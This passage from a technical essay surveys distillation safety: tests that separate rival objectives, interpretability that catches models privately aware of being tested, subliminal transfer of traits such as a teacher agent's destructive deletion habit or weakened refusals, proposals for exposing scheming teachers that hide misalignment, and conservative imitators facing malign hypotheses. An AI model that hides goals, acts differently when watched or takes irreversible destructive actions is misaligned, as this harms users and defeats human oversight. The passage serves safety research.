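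This is close to distillation. The researchers produced the better answers by giving a model extra instructions and recording what it wrote, then trained the student on those answers without the instructions. Examples that included the reasons for the right action helped far more than examples of the action alone, which helped little even in situations much like the test. But nobody had proved the teacher safe, and the researchers measured only behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave. If so, it misgeneralized without acting strategically.

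Other results differ on how far the effects of such training carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final stages of training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so both results could hold in their own settings. This uncertainty is a reason to repeat the tests on a distilled student after every later stage of training.

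In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in development, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against a measured failure can therefore generalize. However, people already knew how to measure all ten failures, which isn't true of a student's unknown objective.

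Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is less hopeful overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This summarises the team's experience with models trained in several ways, so it is only indirect evidence about distillation. Still, it suggests that it is risky to assume a student which copies safe behaviour in one setting has acquired the goal behind it.

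### Building situations that separate the rivals

The most direct test is to list the objectives that would explain the student's behaviour so far, then construct situations in which those objectives would lead to different actions. In the warehouse example, engineers move the green light. In the lamp example, they cut the lamp's power and check whether the student keeps pressing the button. In the example with two slot-machine arms, they change the payout ranges so that an infra-Bayesian agent would switch arms and an averaging agent wouldn't. In each new situation, the student's action is correct if it matches the teacher's.

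A single situation can rule out many rival objectives, so it is best to choose the one where the remaining candidates differ most in the behavior they predict. Engineers should keep the test situations out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on them could improve the score without fixing the underlying problem, which would also make the test useless.

The test misses objectives that nobody thought to list, and there may be a great many. About a million objectives have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, and about a trillion have descriptions shorter than 40. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect separating the intended objective from every simpler one to become exponentially harder as the intended one becomes more complex. Adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs automatically, can help. A student with a different objective may also pass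 every test if it can recognize tests, so the test situations should look as much like real use as possible.

### Comparing students from different random starts

Students trained from different random weights may generalize differently even if their losses are equally low. Engineers can train several students on the same data, run them in many new situations and look for disagreements. This is useful when the teacher is slow, because the students are fast and the teacher only has to decide the cases where they disagree. Engineers may also notice rival objectives in the disagreements that nobody had considered.

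If each start independently has a 20% chance of producing the wrong objective, ten students have an 89% chance of including at least one that learned it. At 1%, the chance is only about 10%, and it would take about 300 students to raise it to 95%. The new situations must also separate the objectives, since students with different objectives will still behave the same way wherever the light is at bay 1.

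Agreement among the students is weak evidence when they all share the same bias. If "bay 1" is easier to learn than "the bay with the green light", the students may make the same mistake from every starting point. Varying the network's design and the selection of training runs makes this less likely, but all the students still learn from the same teacher's records. Strategic students could also agree in tests as long as they all recognized the tests.

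### Looking inside the network

Different procedures can give the same outputs, so it makes sense to examine the procedure itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. They checked these findings with independent methods.

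A student that imitates its teacher only under observation would have to distinguish tests from real use. But an honest student could also suspect that it is being tested, so suspicion alone doesn't show that a student has a hidden goal. To find out whether the suspicion affects the student's behavior, engineers would need to change it inside the network and see whether the student's actions change.

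The descriptions can be wrong or incomplete, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require a faithful explanation. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers aren't close to a complete account of how a large network works, either. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its effort from that aim towards nearer-term safety work, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

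It is safer to keep at least one inspection method out of training than to train the student until inspection finds nothing wrong. Hubinger and colleagues warn that selecting networks by their internals may work only if the method is better at finding problems than the network is at hiding them. Anything the held-out method finds is a reason to construct a new situation and see what the student does.

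## Checking for teacher traits that pass through innocuous data

Comparing a student with its teacher can't reveal a fault that they share. The teacher's theorem covers one property, such as a warehouse planner's rate of collisions, and doesn't rule out that the planner also deletes its logs or parks in front of the fire exit. If it does, a student trained on the planner's decisions will copy these habits along with the safe driving.

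Engineers can look for a habit that appears in the teacher's recorded decisions, but a student can also acquire a trait from records that show no visible sign of it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when teacher and student are neural networks that started from the same weights. A purely theoretical teacher has no weights to share, but many practical teachers, such as KataGo, contain a network, and engineers may well start the student from a copy of it.

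### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and his collaborators described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* recounts the main experiment. The researchers made a language model favour owls, had it continue lists of integers, and trained a student on those lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl.

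The researchers also used teachers that gave malicious answers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

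In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the effect in small Pythia models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did. Among those students, the median gain was 35 percentage points.

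### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and his collaborators also proved a theorem about one small step of training. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from those of an unchanged copy by about JΔ. If that copy is the student, one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is proportional to

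Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher changed by a single step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step can't reduce the student's preference, whatever inputs the student trains on.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its score for some number is a + b, and its score for owls is a. Training the teacher to favor owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. The student starts with the same zero weights and is trained only to match that number score. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.05 each, so the student's owl score rises to half the teacher's. In a network with different starting weights, raising a might lower the owl score, and the same training would then lower the student's owl score.

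The theorem also allows a trait not to transfer. If the number score were b alone, the teacher's liking for owls wouldn't affect it, so the student would learn nothing about owls. The proof assumes that the student matches the teacher's output scores directly and on unfiltered data, while Cloud's language models learned from filtered text. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the theorem guarantees the direction of the first training step but not of later ones.

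Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether a trait passes from teacher to student over many training steps. Their teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits, and had three meaningless outputs in addition to the ten for digits. A student with the same starting weights learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it went on to recognize 55% of real digits, where guessing would get 10%. The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three outputs just as well. So you can't always tell from the imitation loss whether a trait has passed on. Removing the component requires knowing the trait in advance and having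 data that measure it.

Different starting weights weaken the effect but don't always prevent it. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, changing both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data cut the share of students that exceeded every control from 97% to 19%. The median gain among those students fell from 35 points to 0.8, though one still gained 61 points. In OLMo, another family of models, the median gain fell less, from 9.6 points to 2.5, when both the starting weights and the pretraining data differed.

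### A teacher agent that prefers deletion

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that a teacher can pass on a habit of destructive action as well as a harmless trait such as a favourite animal. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was correct, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that never call for deletion, such as reading files. They discarded every plan with a word related to deletion and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the student could delete the file or archive it. The table shows how often the first substantive action was destructive.

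| Teacher and student | Student's model before distillation | Average of three students | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 8.8–59.8% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 0–28.0% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 3.6–37.4% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 2.2–16.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 5.2–22.6% |

An earlier version of the study reported a deletion rate of 100%, up from 5% before distillation, but that figure came from only 20 tasks. The newer figure is much more credible. Results vary enough between students that a single training run can be misleading.

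Some of the increase does not come from the teacher's bias toward deletion. Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, and the students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks did so in 16.4%. Fine-tuning on short plans seems to teach a student to act immediately, and that first action is sometimes destructive.

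The researchers then let the students investigate before acting and carried out their actions in a simulated system. The two kinds of control student now chose a destructive action first in about 5% of trials, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the biased teacher's students did so in 24.9%. Of the runs by the biased teacher's students, 33.9% ended in irreversible destruction, compared with 11.2% for the reversible-action teacher's students and 6.4% for the original model. This is the study's best evidence, because the controls rule out the format as the cause.

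Other results were weaker. In a test with shell commands, the teacher habitually tried one particular command first when changing file permissions. Students picked up this habit in four of five pairings, at rates of up to 55%, but the test had only 20 tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, the student set the most permissive file access first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, and the original model never did. Dang and colleagues accept that this could be noise. A teacher that was destructive only after a certain phrase didn't pass that habit on, although the teacher may have learned it too weakly for a fair test.

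### Why filters miss it

Dang and colleagues also had a language model read each remaining plan and flag any hint of destruction. This check removed one plan in 1,200, and the students' average destructive rate was no lower afterwards (35.5% before, 41.8% after).

A filter that reads one example at a time can't detect a pattern spread across the dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random numbers, preserving only how often each number appeared. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the teacher's preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

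The filter might also create such a pattern. Dang and colleagues' word filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased 8B teachers' plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the surviving tasks could carry information about the bias. Long and Paulo (2026) used no biased teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained models on random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training loss. They chose the numbers deliberately, so this doesn't show that ordinary filters do the same by accident. Dang and colleagues' larger models also acquired the deletion habit even when the filter kept most of the data.

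Distillation on full probabilities can also transfer a trait through the probabilities of words that aren't in the text. For example, a bear-loving teacher may give "bear" an unusually high probability at many points in a text that never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but not to zero.

Developers have met a related problem in practice. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments that trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from various teachers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both behaviours were much rarer when the answers came from other companies' models. Dropping the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost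 no effect on the doubts, but keeping those prompts and taking their answers from a different teacher removed them. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play.

Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that argument, but ordinary generalization from mild examples could explain the findings just as well. Either way, replacing the teacher's answers worked better than deleting them.

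### How much degraded safety passes on

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering their internal activations. They then used each altered model as a teacher and trained students on its answers to harmless prompts. The table shows how often the teachers and students gave unsafe answers when tested on 100 harmful requests.

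| Weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the student's increase over its control divided by the teacher's increase. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, it is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher was almost completely compromised, so a student's safety isn't good evidence of its teacher's. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) observes that Konig and colleagues didn't filter the answers for the trait itself, so some of what the students picked up may have been visible in the answers. In its own experiments, which repeated distillation over several generations, a trait that reached the first student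 faded slowly in later ones but didn't disappear.

Having the student write the training text doesn't prevent transfer either. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher on harmless prompts. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, is the best method for correcting a student in the situations it reaches itself, but it passed on about as much misalignment as training on the teacher's full probabilities for text the teacher wrote, and more than training on the teacher's text alone.

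With the teacher kept fixed, changing the data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared. The kind of task mattered more than the topic. If a teacher gives bad medical advice, its student is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Engineers who test a student only on the teacher's subject could easily miss the problem.

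### Does good character transfer as readily?

The theorem applies to any trait, so a teacher should be able to pass on caution in the same way as a liking for owls. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's alignment, and that aligned data from almost any combination of topic and task was enough. Google DeepMind expects that once developers have a teacher with a behaviour they want, passing that behaviour to later models will be easier.

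Dang and colleagues' reversible-action teacher seems to give the clearest example. On tasks where deletion was the right choice, its students took a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the filter removed only destructive plans, so the students may simply have imitated reversible actions in their training data.

Other evidence suggests that a teacher's traits do not transfer easily. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which made the models less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). SafeLM's on-policy student was as safe as its teacher at first but lost more of that safety in later training.

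Even if good and bad traits transfer equally well, the consequences can be very different. Suppose a teacher refuses every dangerous request, and the student's starting network refuses 40% of them. A transfer ratio of 0.61 would raise the student's refusal rate to about 77%, so it would still comply with nearly a quarter of them. A safety guarantee therefore needs almost complete transfer, whereas the same ratio of 0.61 is enough to pass on a seriously harmful trait.

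### The double bind

In *The distillation double bind* (2026), the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that developers could benefit whether or not a teacher's misalignment passes to its student. Suppose developers suspect a capable model of hiding its misalignment, and they train a weaker, trusted model to imitate it. If the misalignment passes on, they might get a student whose misalignment is easier to demonstrate than the teacher's. If it doesn't, they might get a capable, benign replacement.

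The first case might work because a student can copy a schemer's behaviour without copying its skill at hiding. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an earlier post, suggests that a student might act like an agent picked at random from all those that fit the data, some of which would be bad at hiding. In the second case, the developers can choose training examples that show the teacher's abilities without its bad habits. The post says this could fail if the examples contain sabotage too subtle for anyone to detect, or if they reveal enough about the teacher for training to rebuild the same internal structure.

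One objection is that a student could turn out misaligned by accident even if its teacher is aligned. Redwood Research considers this unlikely. SebastianP, a co-author of the 2026 post, expects real cases to be blatant, such as a student that advocates killing everyone. He would also train control students on trusted data to check for false alarms. Repeating the experiment makes a false alarm more likely. If 2% of students from aligned teachers looked misaligned, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one such student.

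It may also be hard to get traits to pass between different models, as the first case requires. SebastianP's team had found this difficult and was still working on it. He admits that subliminal learning makes the evidence harder to explain to a lab's leaders, and that they might not act on it.

More seriously, developers may not be able to tell which case they are in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the teacher is misaligned, a misaligned teacher produces a visibly misaligned student 30% of the time, and an aligned one does so 1% of the time. A visibly misaligned student then raises the probability that the teacher is misaligned from 10% to 77%, which would justify a serious investigation. A student that looks benign lowers it only to about 7%, and that student might have inherited the misalignment along with the ability to hide it. The proposal is therefore better for catching a bad teacher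 than for certifying a replacement.

### Control students and tests of behaviour

Engineers should choose the student's starting network according to how much they trust the teacher. Starting from the teacher's own network often improves distillation, and is reasonable if they are happy to pass on all of the teacher's traits. If they trust only the property in the theorem, a separately trained network is safer, though not a complete defence: Dang and colleagues' Llama teacher made Qwen students more destructive on average.

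The next step is to train a control student from a clean teacher, with the same starting network, prompts, format and amount of data. Engineers can then estimate what the suspect teacher passed on by comparing the two students. If nobody knows which teachers are clean, engineers can build two that satisfy the same theorem but contain networks trained from different starting weights, and compare their students. This comparison can't reveal a trait that both teachers share.

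They should repeat the comparison several times. In Dang and colleagues' five pairings, 3 of the 15 students were no more destructive than the original model, so a test with one student would miss the effect about one time in five. With three independent students, the chance that none would show it is less than 1%.

The tests should use situations where both the good and the bad action are plausible, because a student's habits show most clearly there. They should also cover traits related to the suspected one, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that these often pass on as well. Inspecting the student's weights may provide leads on traits that nobody suspects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying acquired traits from how the weights changed, without access to the training data.

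Like any tests of ordinary size, these tests find common habits but can miss rare ones. Explicit prohibitions aren't fully reliable either. Dang and colleagues' student models mostly obeyed them, with destructive-action rates of 0–3% in nearly every setting but 14.1% in one. Ordinary code should therefore still require a person's approval for actions that can't be undone.

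## Having the student ask the teacher when plausible models disagree

A student could refer risky decisions to the teacher if it could identify them. A single network's confidence is a poor guide, as KataGo's losses showed. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead uses disagreement among models of the teacher. Its student, a conservative imitator, keeps many such models, acts alone only to the extent that all the plausible ones agree, and otherwise lets the teacher decide.

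### How the student decides when to ask

Each model gives every action a probability after any history, and each starts with a prior weight. At every decision, the student does the following:

1. Rank the models by their current weight.
2. Form a top set. A model belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Engineers choose α, and a smaller α lets in more models.
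3. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, ask the teacher, whose answer becomes the action.
5. After an answer, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to the teacher's action, then rescale. The student's own actions leave the weights unchanged, because they are no evidence about the teacher.

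Suppose a car's student has three models of its teacher and two possible actions.

| Model | Weight | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, all three models are in the top set. The lowest probability among them is 0.1 for braking and 0.2 for driving on, so the student asks with the remaining probability of 0.7. If it asks and the teacher brakes, C's weight falls to 0.015 and C leaves the top set. In the same situation, the student would then brake with probability 0.7, drive on with probability 0.2, and ask with probability 0.1.

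If C was the right model, dropping it was a mistake, because the student will now brake far more often than the teacher would. A smaller α reduces the chance of this mistake, but the student asks more questions. With α = 0.001, the student drops C only after the teacher has braked three times in a row. If C is right, the probability of that is 0.1%, compared with 10% for braking once. Until the student drops C, it keeps asking 70% of the time.

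In the paper's test, the teacher works at a travel agency and tells a restaurant team what each of three clients wants that night. Each instruction has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the teacher says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities fits the past recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own.

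With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the student asked the teacher about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the student asked at about 4% of those steps. The result is encouraging, but the problem was easy because the list of models was short and contained the teacher's exact policy.

### What the theorems guarantee

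Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of actions and θ the student's probability of asking at a given decision, and define s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). The main theorems are as follows:

- The expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most s. The student may never stop asking entirely, but questions must become rarer. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the student would ask about 2,000 times in the first million.
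- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is in the top set at every decision.
- If the true model stays there, the reverse KL divergence over the first t decisions is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w). The total can keep growing, but the average per decision goes to zero.
- Let p be the probability of some event in the first t decisions when the teacher makes them all, and q the probability that the event happens under the student while the true model stays in the top set. Then ln(q/p) ≤ (t²s/q)^(1/3), so q goes to zero as p does.

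The guarantee about the top set holds because, under Bayesian updating, one over the true model's weight doesn't rise on average. Since this quantity is positive and starts at 1/w, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. In the travel agency, α/w is about five in a billion. Bengio uses the same argument to bound the probability of harm by considering every theory that remains plausible.

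While the true model is in the top set, the student's own probability for an action can't exceed the teacher's, because it is the lowest of a set of probabilities that includes the teacher's. Asking adds θ times the teacher's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the teacher's. In the car example, if A is the true model and C has left the top set, the student's total probability of braking is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, which is 1.1 times the teacher's.

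Multiplied over a run, this gives the closeness in ratio needed for rare events. If θ never exceeded 0.001, a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ over 100 decisions would rise to at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, plus at most α/w for the chance that the true model drops out.

The last theorem doesn't need a cap on how bad an event is, because it limits the event's probability rather than an expected loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that people already keep the worst events very unlikely, so a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. The theorem also doesn't need restarts. Earlier theory, including DAgger's, assumes that a learner can restart in a fresh copy of its environment, but a student that learns from a sales representative, for example, can't restart a relationship with a client it has offended. The conservative imitator's bound covers a single unbroken run, beginning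 when the student knows nothing.

Numerically, though, the bound is extremely weak. The limit on asking is only an average, and the catastrophe might occur mostly in rare runs where the student asks far more than usual. The inequality keeps q below 1 only if p is below e to the power −(t²s)^(1/3). In the car example with α = 0.001 and C as the true model, s is about 5 × 10¹¹. Over 100 decisions, the bound is then informative only for events to which the teacher gives a probability below about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. The limit on asking is just as loose. In the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post announcing the paper, Cohen was 75% confident that a much tighter bound holds and that the weakness is in the proof.

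Absolute prohibitions carry over much better. If the teacher never takes some action, the true model gives it probability zero, so the lowest probability in the top set is also zero as long as the true model is in that set. The student can then take the action only if the true model has left the top set, which happens with probability at most α/w. This bound is strong enough to use if the true model is on the list and engineers can choose α well below w.

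Choosing α too large can be disastrous. One commenter on the post imagined ten billion equally weighted models, all but one of which behave well until the teacher is distracted and then predict an action that kills the teacher. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so it probably excludes the true one, and the student kills the teacher. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes every model, and the student asks the teacher because the true model disagrees with the rest. Engineers have to guess the true model's weight, w, to set α, but they can usually raise w by letting the teacher make the first decisions. If each answer eliminates half the remaining weight on the other models, 20 answers raise w from one in a million to about one half.

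In their work on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues justify using the conservative imitator as the reference policy by proving that a policy within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the teacher, as long as the true model stays in the top set. However, sometimes no policy is that close to the imitator unless it can decline to act.

### Christiano's counterexample

In an ordinary Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis can predict the teacher correctly for years and then make one well-timed false prediction that causes harm. Alignment researchers call such a hypothesis malign. A conservative imitator asks the teacher instead of acting on the false prediction, because the true model disagrees with it. The number of questions it asks depends on how many malign hypotheses there are.

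In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case where the student has to ask the teacher about every decision. Suppose 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses describe a deterministic teacher, one of them true and 999 malign, and the student has to make 1,000 dangerous decisions. At one of these, which the student can't identify in advance, all 999 malign hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single malign hypothesis disagrees with the rest. So at every decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the student can't tell whether it is the true one.

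The student thus asks about 1/w questions. The number of errors in Bayesian prediction normally grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which here would be about ten. Christiano thought the true model of a person probably has a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), so asking 1/w questions would be hopeless. Cohen agreed the example was valid.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without some assumption about the teacher, a learner either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose rate of asking and regret both go to zero if the teacher's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends this to an agent that must also earn reward. The agent mostly follows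 an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

Cohen replied to Christiano that real hypotheses wouldn't fail one at a time. At first, most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. The student would reach the slow phase only when nearly all the remaining wrong models could predict the teacher but would deviate later. By then, w would matter much less than the ratio of malign weight to true weight. Christiano agreed this was plausible but wanted it proved as a theorem, since the safety argument depends on it.

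### Kosoy's vote

Vanessa Kosoy sketched such an argument for deterministic teachers with two possible actions. Let e be an upper limit on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and d a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The student discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below d. At each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If one action leads by more than e, or no surviving hypothesis predicts the other, the student takes the leading action. Otherwise it asks the teacher and discards every hypothesis that predicted a different action.

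If an action leads the vote by more than e, the student can safely take it without asking, provided the harmless hypotheses are safe to follow on their own. Malign hypotheses can shift the vote by at most e, so the harmless ones alone would have chosen the same action.

The student asks roughly log(1/e) + e/d questions. While the surviving weight is much larger than e, the student asks only if the vote is nearly tied, so each answer removes about half the weight. After about log(1/e) answers, the surviving weight is around e. Each surviving model has weight at least d, so at most about e/d models remain, and each further answer removes at least one.

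For example, let e be one in a thousand and d one in a million. If the hypotheses predicting "brake" have a total weight of 0.4005 and those predicting "drive on" have 0.4001, the lead is 0.0004 and the student asks. About ten answers reduce the surviving weight to a thousandth, and up to 1,000 more may be needed for the rest. The student therefore asks up to about 1,010 questions, compared with up to a million in Christiano's example for the same d.

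Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for deterministic teachers. If the teacher randomizes, malign hypotheses can deviate slightly from its probabilities many times instead of making one obvious error. He expected the number of questions to grow as (e/d)², which would be a million in this example.

Kosoy later pointed out a gap in the safety assumption. A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy would take a long program to describe, even given the teacher's policy. This assumption seems reasonable for elaborate plots but less so for simple accidents.

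### Is the ratio of malign to true weight tolerable?

Christiano gave significant probability to e/d being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require about 10³⁰ questions. He argued that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, a 100-bit difference makes the ratio 2¹⁰⁰.

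Cohen expected the opposite, because a malign hypothesis must compute what the teacher would do and also when and how to deviate, so the part that predicts the teacher should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano replied that a part isn't always shorter than the whole, since a short program can write a much longer one and then run it. For example, a compact reasoner might work out a detailed model of a person that would take many more bits to write down directly. He added that if Cohen were right, engineers could use the shortest program that fits the data, and the scheme would be unnecessary. Cohen accepted this and described the scheme as a precaution in case he was wrong.

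Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when malign hypotheses would deviate. A single question can remove all those that deviate at the same moment. Cohen thought many would choose the same few important moments, because a hypothesis that gave up its best chance would help the group but not itself. Christiano answered that a crowded moment is a bad choice if it is sure to trigger a question. With a billion capable malign hypotheses and only a billion questions available, he expected the student to suffer at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

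Kosoy at first argued that a very large e/d would mean we were probably living in a simulation anyway, but she withdrew this. She also suggested changing the prior. A hypothesis about the physical world has to describe both the laws of physics and where in that world the student's data come from. A malign hypothesis may need fewer bits for the second part, because the beings in it choose which data to supply. Kosoy would let every hypothesis use many bits on that part without penalty, so that this advantage no longer matters. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

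In practice nobody can measure either quantity, so the dispute rests on competing intuitions about the lengths of programs that nobody has written. With a theoretical teacher, engineers already have the definition. If they could put its exact program on the list with a prior weight of one half, e/d would be at most 1, but the student would have to run that program at every decision, which is the computation that distillation is meant to avoid.

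### Realizability and the cost of many models

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the student's list of models includes a correct model of the teacher. This is a more serious difficulty for distillation than for imitating people, because a list of models fast enough to run will rarely include a correct model of a slow teacher. If every model on the list makes the same mistake, the student makes it too, without asking the teacher. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the guarantee would still hold if the best available model also kept bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it. Kosoy hopes that infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave part of the teacher's behaviour unspecified, could replace the realizability assumption.

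Even if the models are fast, the student has to compare a great many, because the top set can hold up to 1/α models. That is 1,000 for α = 0.001 and 10¹⁴ for the travel agency's α. The travel agency was manageable because its 12 features are independent, so the student can track each separately, but neural networks have no such shortcut. Christiano observed that training a network resembles a search for one good hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms probably run a single hypothesis most of the time.

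Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment", first objected that the paper assumed away the problem by making the learner Bayesian. He withdrew this objection when others explained that Bayesian updating stands for the training process and the hypotheses for the networks it might produce. He still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent isn't Bayesian, since it finds whichever good model is easiest to reach and doesn't track the alternatives. Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian reasoning to some degree. That may be true of its predictions on average, but the conservative imitator also needs the other plausible models, which ordinary training discards.

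### Whether it is safe to wait

Kosoy's argument also assumes that asking is never more dangerous than acting, which she says people should question. A student that asks during a skid may crash before a slow teacher answers. The theorem about unlikely events doesn't cover this case, because it requires the environment to respond the same way to an action regardless of who chose it, and the environment responds differently if the teacher's actions arrive a minute later than the student's.

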